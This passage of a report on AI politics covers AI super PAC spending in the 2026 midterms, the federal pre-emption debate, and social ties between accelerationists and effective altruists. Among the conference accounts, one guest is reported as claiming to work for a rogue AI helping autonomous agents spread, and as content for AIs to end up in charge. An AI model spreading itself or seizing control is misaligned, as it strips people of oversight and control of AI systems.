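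Measuring the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones in similar districts who received none. Nobody seems to have done this, and that year's political conditions would make it difficult. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were already angry about the cost of living and a war with Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains. Graham might have lost even if AI had not been an issue.

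Leading the Future may not mind if its candidates would have won anyway. If a donor cares more about earning a congressman's gratitude than about changing who wins, it makes sense to spend on safe seats, and especially on their primaries, because the winner of the primary is almost certain to be elected.

Some candidates the network supported nevertheless favour regulating AI. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, says that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids" and wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, sounds closer to the donors' position, stressing "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

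### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much AI money went into the elections range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because of differences in what was counted.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Money that Leading the Future, its affiliates and its nonprofits said they raised in the second half of 2025 | NOTUS |
| About $50 million | The part of that money in the super PAC's own federal filing | HR NEWS |
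| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's midterm spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

The $250 million is the sum of about $170 million spent by crypto groups and the $79 million. The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, more than the $79 million, probably because they include money other than direct spending on congressional races, such as issue advertisements, transfers to other committees, and the money for Donalds, who wasn't running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, which leaves roughly $17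 million for everything else.

Public First's figure of $63 million is odder, because if Anthropic's condition covered all of its gifts, only about $40 million of what the nonprofit had raised by September was available for elections. The group may have raised more later or through its super PACs, or the figure may include advertising that the law doesn't treat as electoral.

Each of these totals leaves out some of the donors' political spending. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

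### What voters told the pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Fifty-six per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice of candidate.

The second result is surprising, because polls before the election suggested that few voters ranked AI among the issues that would decide their vote. Both may be right, since a voter can call several things a major factor, and someone who cares most about grocery prices may still mention AI if a pollster asks about it. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it counts people worried about their electricity bills along with people worried about extinction. Data centres were certainly unpopular. Stan reports that voters went against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

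This is further evidence against Sacks's theory that rich donors taught Americans to distrust AI. It also suggests some of the accelerationists' favourite arguments have little appeal outside Washington. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said that "beat China" hadn't resonated at all in places where it needed to.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Voters clearly wanted more regulation, but not necessarily the laws that Public First supports. For example, a state law about catastrophic risks from frontier models doesn't help someone who objects to a data center the size of an airport near their home.

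### Pre-emption after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Within three weeks, the result had changed the debate over pre-emption.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on the developers it covers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate companies that use AI and make rules to protect children. Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed their proposal. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators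 from 42 states signed a letter that month against a three-year freeze.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a one-month deadline. For Leading the Future, this would defeat most of the purpose of a national law, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. It would also be awkward to apply, because someone would have to decide whether a state with stricter audits and slower reporting was more protective overall, or else compare the laws clause by clause.

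Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

At a panel on 1 December, the two sides were closer than the campaign advertisements would suggest. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, said that companies wanted consistent rules, not pre-emption "for its own sake". As an example of conflicting state laws, he said that some require websites to check their users' ages, while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.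 Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. a16z wants a similar division, in which Congress regulates development and the states regulate harmful use, but Fiefia also plans to bring back his Utah bill on developers. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) also quotes Fiefia's objection to a three-year freeze: "three years is a lifetime in AI".

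A strict federal law still looks unlikely before 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote requirement as a reason for advocates of regulation to compromise, but it applies equally to his own side. Blocking federal bills was a good strategy when it meant there would be no law, but now it leaves the decision to the states. If Congress does nothing, the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

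## Social ties between accelerationists and effective altruists in the Bay Area

The Curve, a small annual conference in Berkeley, has hosted Brad Carson, Neil Chilson, Helen Toner, Samuel Hammond and Chad Jones, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions*. Carson spent 2026 raising money to defend state AI laws, while Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for light regulation.

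An accelerationist and an effective altruist can share a past, an employer, an investor, a conference or a friend, but having one of these in common doesn't mean they share the others. People who notice such ties sometimes conclude that the two camps are a single social group whose members quarrelled. That may be true of some of them, but the claim is vague because it doesn't specify which ties they share.

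### Where the Extropians ended up

The oldest link is the Extropians' email list. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and they argued online through the 1990s. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Nick Bostrom at Oxford, remembers "a lot of bright, bickering types". Participants included Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, the three men often suspected of having invented Bitcoin, also took part. By 1996 the list's members had already discussed much of what people now say about AI and existential risk.

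Several of the best-known members came to fear AI. Yudkowsky first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. According to the magazine Arc, he then decided that it would kill everyone by default, and he has warned about it ever since. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and Dai writes about AI risk on LessWrong.

Others kept the original optimism. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute as a graduate student, devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, which Andreessen also lists as an enemy. In the newsletter of the Roots of Progress Institute, a progress studies nonprofit, More remarks a little ruefully that he and his co-founder had no money, because Silicon Valley hadn't yet begun giving millions to the organisations that grew out of their movement. Giulio Prisco, an extropian since the 1990s, looked for a reason not to call himself e/acc,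 found none, and welcomed Verdon's movement in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) as a new instance of the same spirit.

Hanson is harder to classify because he is comfortable among rationalists but has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years and doubts that one system will suddenly take over.

The two camps therefore share some intellectual ancestors. This is a weaker tie than shared membership, because Verdon was a small child when the Extropians had these arguments, but the name of his company, Extropic, echoes theirs.

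Bayeslord's own contact with the rationalists seems to have come later and through friends. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he blames his friends' gloom on reading too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and says that he had once gone down a nihilistic "rabbit hole" too. When another speaker asked whether any rationalist had ever made something useful, he suggested *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction. The joke relies on insider knowledge, but a person could pick that up online without ever meeting a rationalist.

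### Three researchers leave Epoch

Career moves are better documented than friendships. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Open Philanthropy provided much of its funding. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch when Besiroglu announced Mechanize, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

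Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, answered Besiroglu's announcement with "How could you?" and called him a traitor. Another user wrote that the news more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on frontier capabilities, and that they had hoped the confirmation wouldn't come from him. Both had thought Besiroglu was on their side, so they responded with a sense of betrayal that Marc Andreessen doesn't provoke.

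The more careful critics on the EA Forum worried about trust and avoided the word "traitor". A funder who wants good forecasts needs researchers who disagree with one another, including some who aren't afraid of AI. If those researchers leave to speed AI up, the funder may decide to hire only people who already share its fears, which would make its forecasts worse. This complaint, which holds even if nobody lied, seems to be the strongest one against the move.

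Another commenter thought that people who accept substantial support from one side owe it some period, though not a lifetime, of not working for the other. He would probably have cleared Barnett, but he didn't want that to become a general rule. A third blamed Besiroglu more than Barnett, because a co-founder has more say in what funders think they are paying for.

Barnett's defenders saw the grants as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped. Some commenters described Epoch's purpose as understanding trends in AI without accidentally speeding it up, which is a different goal from slowing it down. On that description, Mechanize didn't directly oppose the purpose of the grants, although it was hardly what the funders had hoped to encourage.

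The discussion then turned to whether Elmore was a prominent effective altruist. She had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written one of the Forum's more influential posts, but several members considered her campaign fringe, and she has reportedly said she is happy to burn bridges with the movement. Barnett, whom she had accused, had been part of the movement for about a decade. Both had moved away from its mainstream, in opposite directions.

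### Who helped to start the laboratories

The person who first warned about Mechanize on the Forum feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with EA connections start a company that ends up making AI more capable. An Anthropic employee replied that his company's founders had set out to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize barely claimed to be altruistic.

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a much broader accusation in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that people who feared superintelligence inspired others to build it by spending two decades telling everyone that it was possible and supremely powerful. Together, he and Arc describe most of the ties in this table. As noted earlier, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic.

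| Laboratory | People or groups involved | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Yudkowsky | Introduced its founders to Peter Thiel in 2010 |
| DeepMind | Thiel, then a donor to Yudkowsky's institute | $2.25 million, as its first major investor |
| DeepMind | Tallinn | Early investment |
| OpenAI | Future of Life Institute | A conference that Musk and Sutskever attended months before they co-founded the company |
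| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million in 2017, with a seat on the board |
| Anthropic | Tallinn and Moskovitz | Early investment |
| Anthropic | Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX | $500 million |

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board, is married to Daniela Amodei and used to live with her brother Dario. After the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Karnofsky gave up his board seat because of the conflict of interest, and Toner, who had worked for him, replaced him. Starting in 2015, effective altruists also invited the leaders of AI laboratories to recruit at their conferences, according to Landau-Taylor.

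Landau-Taylor is therefore right that worried people helped to found and fund the leading laboratories. His further claim, that they "caused exactly the fate" they wanted to prevent, requires an estimate of what would have happened without them, which he doesn't give. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI equalled 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged in 2015, though it was a larger share of the money that arrived. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Academics and Google researchers developed most of the underlying methods, and few of them became interested in AI because of Yudkowsky.

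DeepMind is probably his best case. In 2010 hardly any investor would listen to someone who wanted to build general intelligence, so one introduction at a party may have helped more than a much larger cheque five years later. Shane Legg, a co-founder, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak. But Legg and Demis Hassabis were able and committed to their idea, and they might have found the money elsewhere a year or two later.

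Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two rationalist leaders in 2013 whether their warnings might start a race. He says both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. If his memory of the conversation is accurate twelve years later, they had considered the danger and carried on without a good answer to it.

An accelerationist who accepts the whole story has an odd problem, because it makes Yudkowsky one of the most successful accelerationists alive.

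### Investors on both sides

Thiel is the clearest example of an investor with ties to both camps. He helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky. By 2025, according to leaked recordings of his private lectures, Thiel was describing Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, saying that Yudkowsky wanted to stop science.

Mechanize's website lists Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster whom Andreessen blocked for answering his manifesto, as an investor. Patel had two of Mechanize's founders on his show around the time the company launched and argued with them about AGI, which he expected much sooner than they did. Andreessen, the accelerationists' best-known backer, also has a business tie to Moskovitz, the effective altruists' largest donor. Andreessen's firm was an early investor in Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded after leaving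 Facebook.

That last tie is weak evidence of a social connection. A venture capital firm owns stakes in hundreds of companies, and Asana makes software that helps office workers keep track of their tasks. An investment shows that two people once expected to make money from the same thing, but they can do that without socializing.

### Conferences at Lighthaven

Effective altruists and rationalists run Lighthaven, a cluster of old houses in Berkeley, according to *Inside the Minds Building the Future*, Rao's notes from attending the 2025 Progress Conference. The progress-studies movement has booked Lighthaven for its annual conference three years in a row.

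Scott Alexander, the blogger who in 2015 had advised supporters of AI charities to be fairly quiet about them, attended the first Progress Studies Conference in 2024, expecting to meet natural accelerationists. In *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, he reports that most of the people he spoke to were worried about safety and didn't really know where AI was going. They mostly supported AI anyway, out of what he calls "some generic loyalty to Progress", an impulse he admits to sharing a little. At a session on California's SB 1047, the lobbyists and other experts disagreed vehemently about how the legislature works. They agreed only in their respect for the bill's author, Scott Wiener, including those whose careers centred on thwarting him.

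The Roots of Progress Institute says over 350 people attended its 2025 conference, where Sam Altman was one of the keynote speakers. It advertised about 400 invitation-only places for *Progress Conference 2026*, scheduled for that October. The 2026 speakers included Wiener, Tyler Cowen and Michael Kremer, an economist whose trials of anti-poverty programmes effective altruists admire. One of the three tracks covered security and resilience, including AI safety. The co-hosts included Chilson's institute, Hammond's think tank and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler, the old Extropian, helped found in the 1980s.

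Other visitors noticed a different mood. The organisers quote the political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who found "a fierce and generalized techno-optimism" and plenty of venture capitalists in 2025. An effective altruist who attended a separate event wrote in *I went to the Progress Summit. Here's what I learned* that it catered to investors and that most attendees had little to say about the risks of AGI. Alexander himself suspected that some sixth sense had drawn him towards the AI conversations, and someone who writes about AI risk will tend to meet people who want to discuss it.

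The Curve, also held at Lighthaven, is the better test because its organisers bring the camps together on purpose. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) says that 220 people attended the first one, in 2024, and in 2026 the institute promised guests that they would meet "accelerationists and safety advocates". Zvi's *The Curve Bends You* describes the first year as a meeting of "the worried and e/accs", with debates and a tabletop exercise. By the second year, he says, the main division was between San Francisco and Washington.

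Zvi's account of that second year, *Bending the Curve*, says the two sides mostly got along. He hardly ever heard anyone call someone else evil. One guest, who posts as Deepfates, told people he worked for a rogue AI and was helping autonomous agents spread, and met with "polite confusion". Zvi thinks Deepfates was content for AIs to end up in charge, and that people never properly discussed this very large disagreement. A reader commented that someone could at least have asked Deepfates why he was doing it.

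In 2026 the organisers applied the Chatham House rule to the whole conference by default, so guests could repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a warm and chatty weekend with an undercurrent of dread "bordering on panic". The rule presumably made people more candid, but it also means readers cannot tell from these accounts whether any accelerationists were frightened, or which ones.

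Not every gathering includes both groups. On a Sunday that autumn, about two dozen people met for a picnic in a San Francisco park that the organiser chose because it lies between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) quotes a software researcher who sees safety largely as an engineering problem, a protester who wants advanced AI development to stop completely, and a man who had turned down Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. The people quoted disagreed a good deal, but none of them wanted AI development to speed up.

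The camps also meet outside California. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* event at Harvard brought together Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is sceptical of both the promises made for AI and the predictions of doom. Public debates like this are poor evidence of friendship, since the participants may never have met before.

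### Who has ties and who doesn't

Former insiders such as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have the best-documented ties to effective altruists. Progress-studies writers come next, because they go to the same conferences and often read the same blogs. Hammond and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, know the Berkeley crowd at least as guests. After one visit, Hammond said he finally had some feel for what makes the place special.

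There is little sign that most of the people who ran the political campaign had social ties to effective altruists. Leading the Future's strategists came from party politics and cryptocurrency. David Sacks talks about effective altruists as a conspiracy to expose, not as people he used to know. Many of the founders who put "e/acc" in their profiles in 2023 may never have met an effective altruist. Many effective altruists live in London or Nairobi and have never been to Lighthaven.

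Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted a fairly conciliatory account of his disagreements with the safety movement in late 2025. He asked for more conversations between people who expect very fast AI progress and sceptics such as the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor. Leicht points out in *A Coalition For The Future* that The Curve had just held a three-hour session of that kind.

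### What a study would have to measure

Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal, mostly from people who enjoyed a conference enough to write about it. Attendees who found it dull probably didn't publish an account. Organisers also chose the guests, and the guests chose whom to talk to.

A proper study would first need a list of people that doesn't depend on whether they socialize in Berkeley. It could start with everyone who publicly supported or opposed SB 1047, for instance. Researchers would then ask them about former employers, funders, housemates, close friends and the people they talk to about AI. They would also need dates, to distinguish friendships that ended in 2023 from those that survived.

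Measuring how separate the two camps are also requires knowing how many ties to expect by chance. Suppose a list has 120 people who worry about AI and 80 accelerationists. If they made friends at random, about 48 per cent of the friendships would be between the camps. If only 10 per cent were, the camps would be fairly separate. But if there were 2,000 friendships in all, a journalist could still find 200 between people who disagree about the dangers of AI.

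Engineers of the same age in the same city tend to know one another, so researchers should also check whether accelerationists know more effective altruists than other Bay Area engineers do. To learn whether these ties have any effect, they would have to follow people over time and see whether those with friends on the other side changed their minds or softened their tactics.

### Whether this is a family dispute

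Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, warns both accelerationists and safety advocates about "the narcissism of small differences". At The Curve in 2025, attendees discussed a bargain in which the safety side would get federal rules for the most powerful models and the accelerationists would get pre-emption of the broader body of state laws. Few of the guests he met would have refused it. *Reflections on The Curve* observes that "doomers and bloomers" often start from the same facts.

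The two groups share at least one major belief, that AI will be very important. At a 2025 event, guests stuck pins in a board to show how important they expected it to be, and nearly all of them ranked it with agriculture, fire or the rise of the human species. The lowest pin put AI in the range of electricity and the internet, but the person who had set up the board said he had placed that one himself as an example. The organisers had said beforehand that everyone they invited would expect AI to be transformative, so the agreement is less striking than it looks.

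The word "family" understates the stakes. The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks began in the same party, read the same books and went to the same cafés in exile, but their quarrel still mattered to Russia. Accelerationists and effective altruists can agree that AI will be enormously powerful and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

Spending weekends together did not keep the two sides from fighting. Leicht advised his fellow guests to "think twice before unleashing your PAC" on somebody nearly as optimistic about technology as they were. The following June, the two super PAC networks opposed each other in Alex Bores's primary. Carson, who co-founded one of them, had been to the conference, but most of the money on the other side came from people who aren't on the organisers' published guest list.

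The family description fits the argument over Mechanize quite well and helps explain why that argument was so bitter. It fits the midterm campaign badly and leaves out people who never belonged to either camp, such as Kak, the state legislators, and the voters who turned against data centres.

### Whether ties discredit an argument

Critics on both sides cite social ties to discredit their opponents. Barnett's opponents mention his former job at Epoch as if it refuted his views, and Landau-Taylor treats the laboratories' early funders as a reason to ignore their warnings. Neither inference works when readers can check the argument itself. Barnett's old salary has no bearing on whether his estimate of how many people would die during a delay is too high. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create DeepMind, he may be a bad strategist, but he could still be right about the danger.

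Social ties matter more when people have to trust someone's judgement. Few readers can repeat a laboratory's safety test or see how a foundation chose its grants, so it's reasonable for them to ask whom the people responsible are married to or used to work for. The usual remedies are to disclose the tie or step aside. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board when his wife helped to start a rival. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research group, resigned as a trustee of Anthropic within months to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. Both resignations show people noticing a conflict and acting on it, though Landau-Taylor reports them in an essay meant to show how entangled everyone is.

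Close ties also make agreement less informative. If ten researchers who eat lunch together all put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, that is much weaker evidence than the same estimate from ten strangers, because one persuasive colleague may have convinced the other nine. The same is true of ten investors who own shares in the same companies, follow one another on X and all think the danger is imaginary.
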